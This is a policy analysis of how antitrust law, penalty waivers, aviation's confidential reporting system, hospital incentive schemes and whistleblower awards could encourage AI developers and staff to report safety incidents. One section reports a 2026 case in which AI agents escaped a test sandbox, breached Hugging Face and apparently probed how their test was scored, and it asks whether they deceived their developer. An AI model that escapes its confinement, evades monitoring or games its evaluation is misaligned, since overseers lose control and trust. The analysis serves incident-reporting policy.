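Competition raises the cost of sharing because a rival that fixes its model may win customers from the company that helped it. If each finding worth 10 to a rival costs the sharer 3 in lost business, the sharer's c rises from 4 to 7. The threshold then rises from 0.40 to 0.70 when withholding is always seen, and from 0.87 to 0.96 when q is 0.1. Sharing can still be worthwhile between close competitors. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) modelled companies that share security information and found that sharing was worth more to them when customers could easily switch between their products. The incentive to share depends largely on whether a failure sends customers to a rival or makes them distrust the whole industry. After a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, customers seem at least as likely to distrust all chatbots as to switch to a rival's.

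American antitrust law allows much of this sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical details, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. It does not cover prices, output, costs or strategic plans, and it doesn't settle whether AI developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Jailbreak collections like those Forum members exchange fit the statement well. A warning that a company's unreleased model has acquired a dangerous capability fits less well, because rivals also learn from it what the company may launch next.

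Four consumers have brought an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google over the pace of AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Engineers discussing a flaw with a competitor would therefore be wise to avoid mentioning release dates.

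Companies and officials disagree about whether sharing needs a new antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has gone into an annual defence bill. It also quotes OpenAI's policy chief as saying that the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry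 Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The debate continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough.

The concern about large developers also applies to contribution rules. If the leading companies set a minimum that only they can meet, a smaller competitor could argue that they have shut it out of information it needs to sell a safe product. Scaling the minimum to each company's size would weaken that argument. An exchange that wants more certainty can request a business review, in which it describes its rules to the Justice Department in advance and asks whether the department would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading AI company with a concern "would get a meeting".

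## Legal protection in exchange for reporting

Advance approval from the Justice Department can reassure a sharing exchange, but a company that has already broken a rule needs to know that it will be better off reporting the violation than keeping quiet. An authority can make reporting the better choice by waiving part of the penalty for violators who report themselves. The waiver is a reward worth as much as the penalty it removes, even though the authority pays nothing. American aviation has used such waivers since 1968.

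### How much of the penalty to waive

Let F be the penalty for a violation and K the other costs of reporting it, such as legal fees and lost customers. Let p be the chance that the authority discovers the violation if the firm stays silent, and s the share of the penalty that it waives if the firm reports. On average, silence costs the firm pF. Reporting costs it K plus whatever part of the penalty remains, so it reports when

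(1 − s)F + K < pF

which is the same as s > 1 − p + K/F.

Suppose that F is $10 million, K is $1 million and p is 0.3. Silence costs the firm $3 million on average, so the authority has to waive more than 80% of the penalty to make reporting cheaper. If it waived only half, reporting would cost the firm $6 million, twice as much as silence.

The authority can also raise the penalty a firm expects if it stays silent. If it doubled its chance of discovering the violation to 60%, it would need to waive only a little over half the penalty. A further $10 million penalty for firms caught hiding a violation would have the same effect. But if p is 0.1 or lower, even a full waiver won't make reporting worthwhile, because the $1 million cost of reporting is at least as large as the penalty the firm expects. For many near misses inside an AI company's own test environment, p is probably this low, since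 outsiders rarely hear of them.

The firm also has to trust the offer. If it sees a 25% chance that the authority will refuse a promised full waiver, it values the promise at only 75% of a guaranteed waiver and does not report.

Waivers weaken deterrence when they are larger than necessary. With a 90% waiver, the firm in the example pays $2 million for a violation that would otherwise have cost it $3 million on average, so it has less reason to avoid the next one. An authority could limit this loss of deterrence by waiving only slightly more than the threshold, but the threshold differs between firms and the authority can only guess at it.

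### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

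The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. On the reporting form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But the reports went to the FAA, which could fine pilots or suspend their licences, and most aviation organisations opposed the programme. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, recounts that the airline pilots' union told the agency "you cannot be the recipient of the information". In April 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead.

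The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone can send NASA a report. Contributors write their name on a strip of the form, and NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. NASA also removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them in enforcement, and it says that NASA has never breached their confidentiality. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

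The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. In that case, it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent, and it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
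- The pilot can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Because of the ten-day limit, pilots usually have to decide whether to report a mistake before they know whether the FAA has noticed it. Pilots who make an honest mistake therefore have a reason to file immediately and keep the strip.

Contributors need a much smaller waiver to make reporting worthwhile when reports go to NASA. In the first example, a contributor who reported was certain to pay whatever part of the penalty the authority did not waive. A confidential report leaves the chance of discovery at p, so the contributor expects to pay p(1 − s)F + K and reports when s > K/(pF). The table uses the same $10 million penalty and $1 million reporting cost.

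| Chance of discovery if silent (p) | Waiver needed when the authority gets the report | Waiver needed when the recipient keeps it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No waiver is enough | No waiver is enough |
| 0.3 | More than 80% | More than 33% |
| 0.5 | More than 60% | More than 20% |
| 0.9 | More than 20% | More than 11% |

Reporting takes pilots only the time needed to fill in a form, so even a modest waiver would make it worthwhile. The FAA waives the whole fine or suspension, although a pilot found to have committed a violation can't get another waiver for five years.

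NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it alerts those who can. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas told a pilot flying at night to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The report of this incident was the second of its kind that NASA had received. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

### What raised the number of reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The monthly average rose from about 400 reports at the start to 8,841 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The total passed 2.3 million in 2026.

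Growth in the number of reports doesn't by itself show that legal protection worked. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, so the number of reports depends partly on how much people fly. Online forms have also made reporting easier.

The changes of 1975 and 1976 provide a better test of whether a promise of protection is enough to increase reporting. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony to Congress that reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. The FAA's own form had already promised not to punish contributors, so the promise alone can't explain the increase. Pilots seem to have needed a recipient they trusted. However, other changes could also explain some of the increase. The aviation organisations that had opposed the first programme began recommending the new one to their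 members, and the new waiver was broader, since one report protected everyone involved in an incident.

Supporters of immunity also cited an earlier FAA study of near collisions. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports then fell so far that it abandoned the study. The dates don't match the FAA's own documents. *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) announced a one-year study, but *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1970) extended the immunity to the end of 1971. An official chronology that Brown (2007) reproduces in *FAA History Lesson* gives a different reason for ending it, that later reports had only confirmed the findings from 1968. Reports may well have fallen after 1971, but this episode is weak evidence without the numbers.

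The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and reporting continued to grow. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (1997)* describes an increase from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. This suggests that contributors didn't need the broader immunity. However, the new rules protected only the person who filed, so two pilots involved in the same mistake now each had a reason to send a report. Some of the increase may have been duplicate reports of the same events.

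Most contributors probably weren't trying to escape a specific punishment. Eisenbraun cites a study in which only about 3% of reports concerned FAA enforcement matters. Some of the other 97% may have come from people who weren't sure whether they had broken a rule and wanted protection in case they had. Other contributors may only have wanted someone to fix a hazard.

Air traffic controllers also filed far more voluntary reports after they got their own programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). As in 1976, several things changed at once, so the increase can't be credited to legal protection alone.

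An independent recipient is also less likely to lose or overlook unwelcome reports. After the US government dismissed most air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, the FAA often cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. The agency later raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and near collisions turned out to have been rising all along. An AI developer that promotes its low number of incidents would have a similar reason not to look for missing reports.

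### Lost accountability

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, made the strongest attack on the waiver when he proposed abolishing it in 1979. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing," he said, "and freedom from accountability is quite another." He said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. If he was right, immunity protected about a quarter of the pilots the FAA would otherwise have punished. Bond also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

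John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed the figures. He said that about 28% of the cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, and that another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Those cases are poor evidence against immunity, but his objections don't cover the remaining cases, which make up about a third of Bond's total.

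Under the compromise, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to people who had filed their own report and had no previous violation, instead of protecting everyone involved in an incident. It also began completing its investigations even when a report existed, so that it could record a violation. The FAA later shortened the look-back period for previous violations to five years.

A drawback of exclusions is that they make protection less certain. The law firm Shackelford describes a case where a pilot lost the waiver because the US accident investigation board, which hears pilots' appeals, decided that his conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Someone who reads about such a case may still report, since a confidential report can't be used against her, but she can't count on receiving the waiver.

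Companies take a bigger risk because they report directly to the FAA. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) describes a separate scheme for companies that disclose their own apparent violations. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA can refuse legal protection after a company has confessed, if it decides that the violation casts doubt on the company's competence to operate. An AI developer that reports a serious failure to its regulator would face the same risk, because the report might suggest that the developer can't control its models, and a regulator could hardly promise to ignore that.

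### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block them and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face.

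| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach and says that an autonomous AI agent carried it out |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish theirs |

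The later reports changed the public's understanding of the attack. In July, the agents seemed to have broken in to steal the answers to their test. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI may not have been legally required to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. Such an incident must meet three tests to qualify.

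| Test | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Possibly, but the agents may simply have used every means available, and nobody had shown publicly that they tried to hide it |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and not whether the agents would attack a real company |
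| It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited |

California officials judged that the breach fell below their state's threshold. New York's RAISE Act did not apply because it takes effect only in January 2027. Even where these laws apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary statement than it would have from a mandatory report.

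Arnold and Llerena criticise the laws for requiring a developer to know how dangerous an incident was before reporting it, when one purpose of a report is to find that out. They would require reports of anything that reveals unexpected capabilities or a security failure, whether or not it has caused harm. The FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would partly do this. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if no harm resulted, and the federal rule would replace the three states' reporting requirements.

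A waiver would have done little to encourage OpenAI to come forward. If the company had broken no reporting rule, a state had no penalty for silence to waive, and a regulator can't normally waive a victim's right to sue. OpenAI also had reason to disclose without a waiver, because once Hugging Face had gone public, it could expect somebody to trace the attack eventually. With a 90% chance of discovery, the firm in the earlier example would need a waiver of only a little over 20%.

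### Scrutiny of companies that volunteer

Arnold and Llerena also claim that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They don't test this claim, and the breach offers only limited evidence about it.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. This seems to fit the claim, but OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely voluntary, because the victim had disclosed the attack first. The breach was also alarming enough to attract a senator's attention however it became known. At the end of September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

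A company that discloses an incident could fare worse than one that hides it, even if companies caught hiding incidents are treated more harshly. Suppose that investigations take up 10 weeks of a company's time if it discloses an incident and 25 weeks if it is caught hiding one. With a 30% chance of being caught, a company that hides an incident loses 7.5 weeks on average, so disclosing is worse. Once the chance exceeds 40%, hiding is worse. With these invented numbers, disclosing would leave a developer worse off after a near miss that only it knows about, but not after an attack whose victim has already gone public.

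A proper test would compare similar incidents that became public in different ways. It would also have to account for incidents that never became public, which attract no scrutiny and can't appear in the data.

### Safe harbours and liability bills

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection than companies do, because they may face legal threats even when they have done nothing wrong. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main US anti-hacking law. That policy may not cover research on AI flaws that aren't security problems, such as testing whether a chatbot discriminates.

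The bounty platform HackerOne has tried to fill the gap with a safe harbour that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over research the company authorised. These companies can then display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

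The promise binds only the companies that make it. If the imaginary researcher finds a flaw that affects five companies and only three have adopted the safe harbour, she still faces the original risk at the other two. The promise also can't prevent a prosecution. Individual companies' terms can also be narrower. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, protects people who test only to find a vulnerability to report and do no more than they need to prove it exists. A researcher who measures how often a model fails may need thousands of attempts, so she would want to know in advance whether the policy covers them.

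The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from civil lawsuits over errors that their AI products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents that describe how the model works, how it was tested and where it fails. They would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure, and would lose the protection if they missed the deadline.

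Like the FAA's ten-day condition, the 30-day rule removes protection from those who delay. But a pilot's waiver covers one violation that she has reported, while the RISE Act would protect a developer from a whole class of lawsuits, including those over unforeseen failures. Patients and clients would lose the right to sue the developer, except in cases of recklessness or deliberate misconduct. They could still sue the doctor or lawyer, who may know much less than the developer about how the model fails.

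The 2025 version of California's SB 813 tied legal protection to inspection instead of disclosure. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models as safe, and developers could have used the certification as a defense against claims for injury or property damage. This might encourage developers to show inspectors known flaws. It could also encourage them to hide flaws they discover after certification, unless they would lose the certification for failing to report them.

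| Offer | Who gains protection | What they must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA waiver | Pilots and other aviation staff | Report to NASA within ten days | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations |
| HackerOne safe harbour | Outside researchers | Test in good faith | Companies that haven't adopted it |
| RISE Act | Developers whose products professionals use | Publish documents and update them | Harm to people who use AI without a professional |
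| SB 813 (2025 form) | Developers with certified models | Pass an inspection | Incidents after certification |

None of the three AI offers is designed mainly to reward companies for reporting incidents. The Shared AI Findings Exchange wouldn't give developers such a reward either, because its draft rules include no formal legal protection.

### Copying the aviation system

Other proposals follow the aviation model more closely. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) suggested a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that sets standards but doesn't enforce them. Contributors could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports. The paper estimated that the hub would cost $10 million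 to $25 million a year.

Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. NASA receives reports from many thousands of people, and the FAA won over aviation organisations partly by removing references to individual airlines and aircraft models from the database. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so readers could often guess who had reported an unusual incident. If the hub removed the model's name and capabilities to prevent this, other developers might not be able to tell whether their own models had the same flaw. The hub could instead publish combined findings from several companies, but would have to wait for enough similar reports.

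The aviation waiver also depends on the FAA having penalties to waive. A hub at NIST could offer AI developers confidentiality, but another authority would have to agree to any relief from penalties. The hub would probably suit near misses, which rarely lead to penalties, better than serious incidents that could lead to lawsuits.

### Mandatory reports alongside voluntary ones

The Frontier Model Forum has reason to worry that mandatory reporting will make its members share less, because it increases the harm they expect from sharing. But aviation shows that mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist.

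American airlines and pilots have to report accidents, and under the FAA's circular, a voluntary report doesn't replace any report that other rules require. NASA still receives about 100,000 voluntary reports in a normal year. The barrier between NASA and the FAA's enforcement staff seems to protect voluntary reporting. A similar barrier would answer the Forum's objection better than narrow reporting laws would. A legislature could require reports of serious incidents while forbidding regulators to obtain or use what companies tell each other through a confidential exchange. Regulators could still punish a company using evidence from elsewhere, as the FAA can.

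Arnold and Llerena reply that voluntary reporting alone puts the most open companies at a disadvantage. When every developer must report the same events, customers and politicians have less reason to single out those that do. A penalty for not reporting also means that a smaller waiver is enough to persuade a company to report. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend both mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST. Wei and Heim also consider how thresholds for mandatory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels.

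Mandatory reporting can still lead companies to test less rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues warned, especially if a law covers only the results of risk assessments and doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for testing. The FAA deals with deliberate ignorance by starting its ten-day limit when a pilot should have known about a violation, even if she didn't. An AI law could likewise start the deadline when, for example, a developer's logs first showed that an agent had left its sandbox.

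## Rewards for employees and professionals who report

A developer's logs may contain evidence that an agent has left its sandbox, but the company won't know until an employee reads them and reports it. Reporting can be risky because the managers who decide the employee's pay and promotion may not want to hear about the problem.

The closest tests of paying staff for safety reports come from hospitals. Doctors, like engineers, notice failures while doing other work and usually don't report them. Routledge and Bracchi's *Improving the spontaneous reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported.

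### Fees for reports of drug reactions

| Place | Reward for each report | Before | With the reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | About £2.71 | Very few reports | Almost 50 times as many | – |
| Northern Sweden | Two lottery tickets, worth about €5 | 39 suspected reactions | 62 suspected reactions | 40% serious, against 32% in a county without the offer |
| Zhengzhou, China | 20 yuan, with a 50-yuan fine for withholding | 29 reports a year | 277 reports a year | No rise in serious reports |
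| Wales | Credits towards professional training | 224 reports a year | 767 reports a year | 87% appropriate, up from 71% |

*Stimulating reporting of adverse drug reactions by using a fee* (Feely, Moriarty and O'Connor, 1990) describes the best-known test, in which junior doctors in Ireland were paid for six weeks to report adverse drug reactions. Reports rose, then fell substantially within six weeks of the fee ending. Routledge and Bracchi take the fall as a sign that the money mattered. But the doctors also handed their reports to a designated colleague, and that convenience may explain part of the rise.

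Judging by the Haifa results, a token fee for something people used to do unpaid should have reduced reporting. Perhaps it didn't because hardly any doctors were reporting in the first place, which left very little voluntary effort for the fee to crowd out.

Sweden's trial was smaller but better controlled. Doctors in two counties received a letter about why reporting matters, and in one county the letter also promised lottery tickets for reports made over the next six months. Reporting rose by 59% from the same period a year earlier in the county with the tickets and did not change in the other. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in ten. About 80% of the doctors who answered a questionnaire in the county with the tickets didn't believe that a small payment would improve reporting.

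Chang, Xi and colleagues (2017), in *A time series analysis of the effects of financial incentives*, studied a university hospital in Zhengzhou that paid doctors 20 yuan for each drug reaction they reported and fined them 50 yuan for each unreported one that pharmacists found in patients' charts. A doctor who expected the pharmacists to find half of the reactions she withheld would gain 45 yuan on average by reporting one. Reports reached 666 a year in the second three years of the scheme, though Chang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the hospital's management rules. The number of serious reports did not change, possibly because the bonus was the same for a rash as for liver failure and rashes are easier to find.

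In the table, only the Welsh figures include report quality after the reward ended. Family doctors earned the credits through a distance-learning course on drug safety, so they learned what to report while they had an incentive to report it. In the year after the scheme, the number of reports fell to 249 and the share that were appropriate fell to 76%, both close to their starting levels. If doctors had retained what they learned, the share should have fallen less. Perhaps the most careful reporters had taken part for the credits and stopped when the scheme ended.

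A hospital in Saudi Arabia relied mainly on recognition. It publicly commended staff who reported drug reactions and nominated them for a monthly award, which came with a day off. Reports rose by about 41 a month. The day off is worth money, so the increase can't be credited to recognition alone, but most employers could easily copy the scheme.

### Bonuses for trainee doctors

About 1,000 trainee doctors at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina filed only 74 of its 16,498 safety reports in one year. From 2014, the hospital offered them $200 each if their training programme averaged two reports per trainee over the year. They filed 1,288 reports in the first year, and 516 trainees collected the bonus. The bonuses totalled $103,200, or $85 for each additional report, not counting the time spent reviewing reports. Numbers were similar over the next two years.

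Duke tied payment to each programme's reporting target, so a trainee could collect $200 without reporting anything if her colleagues reported enough. This also gave her colleagues a reason to press her to report. Trainees had no financial reason to keep reporting once their programme had reached its target, or to report serious events rather than trivial ones.

Scott, Weimer and English (2011) describe a similar scheme at a hospital in Oregon, which offered trainees a retirement contribution worth 1.5% of their salary. Reports rose 5.6-fold. Near misses rose from 6% to 27% of trainees' reports, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Financial Incentives and Education May Increase Adverse Outcomes Reporting Among Residents*. This is the most encouraging result in the hospital studies for anyone who wants AI near misses reported, because a near miss leaves no injured patient to prompt a report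 and is easy to forget by the end of a shift.

Both hospitals also taught trainees how to report, and Duke introduced a new online system and scorecards that compared programmes. Teaching can greatly increase reporting without any payment. *Improving Incident Reporting Among Physician Trainees* describes a hospital that gave 73 trainees laminated instructions and held weekly safety rounds, after which they filed a median of ten reports a month, up from one. At another hospital, 97% of first-year trainees thought reporting was important, but 85% had never done it. The most common obstacle was not knowing how. Better teaching and a simpler process increased its trainees' reports from 68 a year to 154. Routledge and Bracchi also cite a pooled estimate from five randomised trials, in which education increased reports of drug reactions about 3.5-fold.

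A children's hospital in California introduced its measures to increase safety reporting one at a time, so the effect of the money is easier to separate from the effects of the other measures. *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* (Vijayan and Limon, 2022) gives the monthly reporting averages for the hospital's 39 trainee posts.

| Stage | Reports a month |
|---|---|
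| Before the project | 0.6 |
| Lectures on reporting | 5.8 |
| Hospital leaders begin to track trainees' reports | 8.8 |
| Trainees hear what happened because of their reports | 12.3 |
| $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 |

Vijayan and Limon say that the prize brought no further increase in reports, although the average in their table went up. Reports had been climbing for two years, so the last increase may only continue that trend. The hospital had reached about three-quarters of its final reporting rate before it spent anything on prizes. Trainees also struggled to think of solutions.

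Reporting one's own mistakes is harder than reporting a faulty drug. *Show me the money, I'll show you my complications* (Cook-Richardson, Addo and Kim, 2022) describes a hospital that paid surgeons to report incidents in their own work, and reporting increased there too. Like those surgeons, an engineer who has misconfigured a sandbox would be reporting her own mistake, and fear of blame may deter her far more than the time it takes to fill in a form.

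### Rewards for a clean record

Many factories and building sites pay a crew a bonus if it goes a month or a quarter without a recorded injury. Employers hope the bonus will make people more careful, but workers can also earn it by not reporting injuries. In a crew of 20 with $100 each at stake, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs her workmates a combined $1,900.

Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) looked for unreported injuries at three American industrial sites. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30% said one had caused them to miss work or restricted what they could do. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Managers were aiming for no reported injuries, and the researchers concluded that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting.

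There is little statistical evidence on whether safety incentives affect the reporting of injuries. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found only two studies that had analysed the question. Neither found a link, although several experts it interviewed thought there was one. Unreported injuries are hard to count, so a study that relies on official records could easily miss the effect.

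Even an honest count of small injuries can be a poor guide to the chance of a disaster. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. The company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, and it based executive bonuses partly on that record. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety portion of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

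An AI company that rewards teams for low incident counts would risk the same problem. If it has 20 incidents a year and the bonus cuts the share that staff report from half to a fifth, the count falls from 10 to 4 without the models becoming any safer. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, so a manager who sees very few reports has some reason to worry.

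Launch bonuses can also penalize reporting, though less obviously. If ten engineers will each receive $20,000 for releasing a model by 1 December, and one of them finds a flaw that would take until January to fix, reporting it would cost her $20,000 and her colleagues a total of $180,000. A $500 award for good safety reports would do little to offset these losses. The company could remove the conflict by extending the bonus deadline whenever a confirmed flaw causes the delay.

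The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration allows employers to pay bonuses for injury-free periods if they also take steps to keep workers reporting. One step it suggested in 2018 was to reward workers who point out unsafe conditions. That would give workers some financial reason to report, although the reward would need to be about as large as the injury-free bonus.

### Awards for whistleblowers

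When an employer doesn't want a report, the reward has to come from someone else. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people who volunteer original information about violations of securities law. If the case produces sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC raises the percentage for important information and for help with the investigation, and lowers it for people who took part in the violation or waited unreasonably long to report it.

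A program that pays whistleblowers a percentage of sanctions needs a rule against delayed reporting because the award grows with the harm. An employee who expects a $2 million fraud to reach $20 million in a year could multiply her award by ten by waiting to report it. A similar scheme for AI would pay for information about disasters but rarely for the warnings that might have prevented them, because a near miss usually leads to no sanctions.

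Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC (7%) or the companies' auditors (10%). In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the whistleblower lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

The study also contains the best evidence that large awards encourage employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the US government. If the suit succeeds, the citizen receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies are especially exposed to such suits because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in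 other ways too, so the awards may not explain the whole gap.

Small rewards could be worse than none. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 American employees what they would do if they discovered illegal conduct at work, and varied the legal incentives each group read about. When people found the conduct deeply offensive, a legal duty to report did much to motivate them, and a low reward could make them less willing to come forward. Large rewards mattered most to people who didn't feel strongly about the conduct. These employees were responding to a hypothetical case, but in a laboratory experiment with real money, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards increased whistleblowing without substantially weakening people's other motives.

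Employers object that awards attract false claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The SEC can bar people who keep filing frivolous claims for awards. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the objection on False Claims Act suits, using court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. Stronger incentives led to more suits, but the government joined a larger share of them and a larger share ended in a settlement, whereas a large increase in worthless claims would have lowered both shares.

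Another objection is that employees will skip the company's own channels and go straight to the authority that pays. The SEC tries to prevent this by treating a whistleblower who tells her employer first as if she had told the SEC on the same day, as long as she follows up within 120 days. It has said that roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem internally, which is reassuring, but the figure covers only award winners. The law also gives employees a reason to go to the SEC first. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the awards, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only her manager has to rely on older and weaker protections.

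### What AI employees have now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing covered employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

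Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response. Regular feedback preceded the third rise in reports at the Californian children's hospital, so the monthly updates may be one of the more useful parts of the law.

SB 53 offers no award for information, but an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover her lawyers' fees.

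The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate sent it to committee. It would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Someone fired for such a report could get the job back with double the lost pay. This too is compensation for retaliation and not a reward, since a person who reports and suffers no retaliation would receive nothing.

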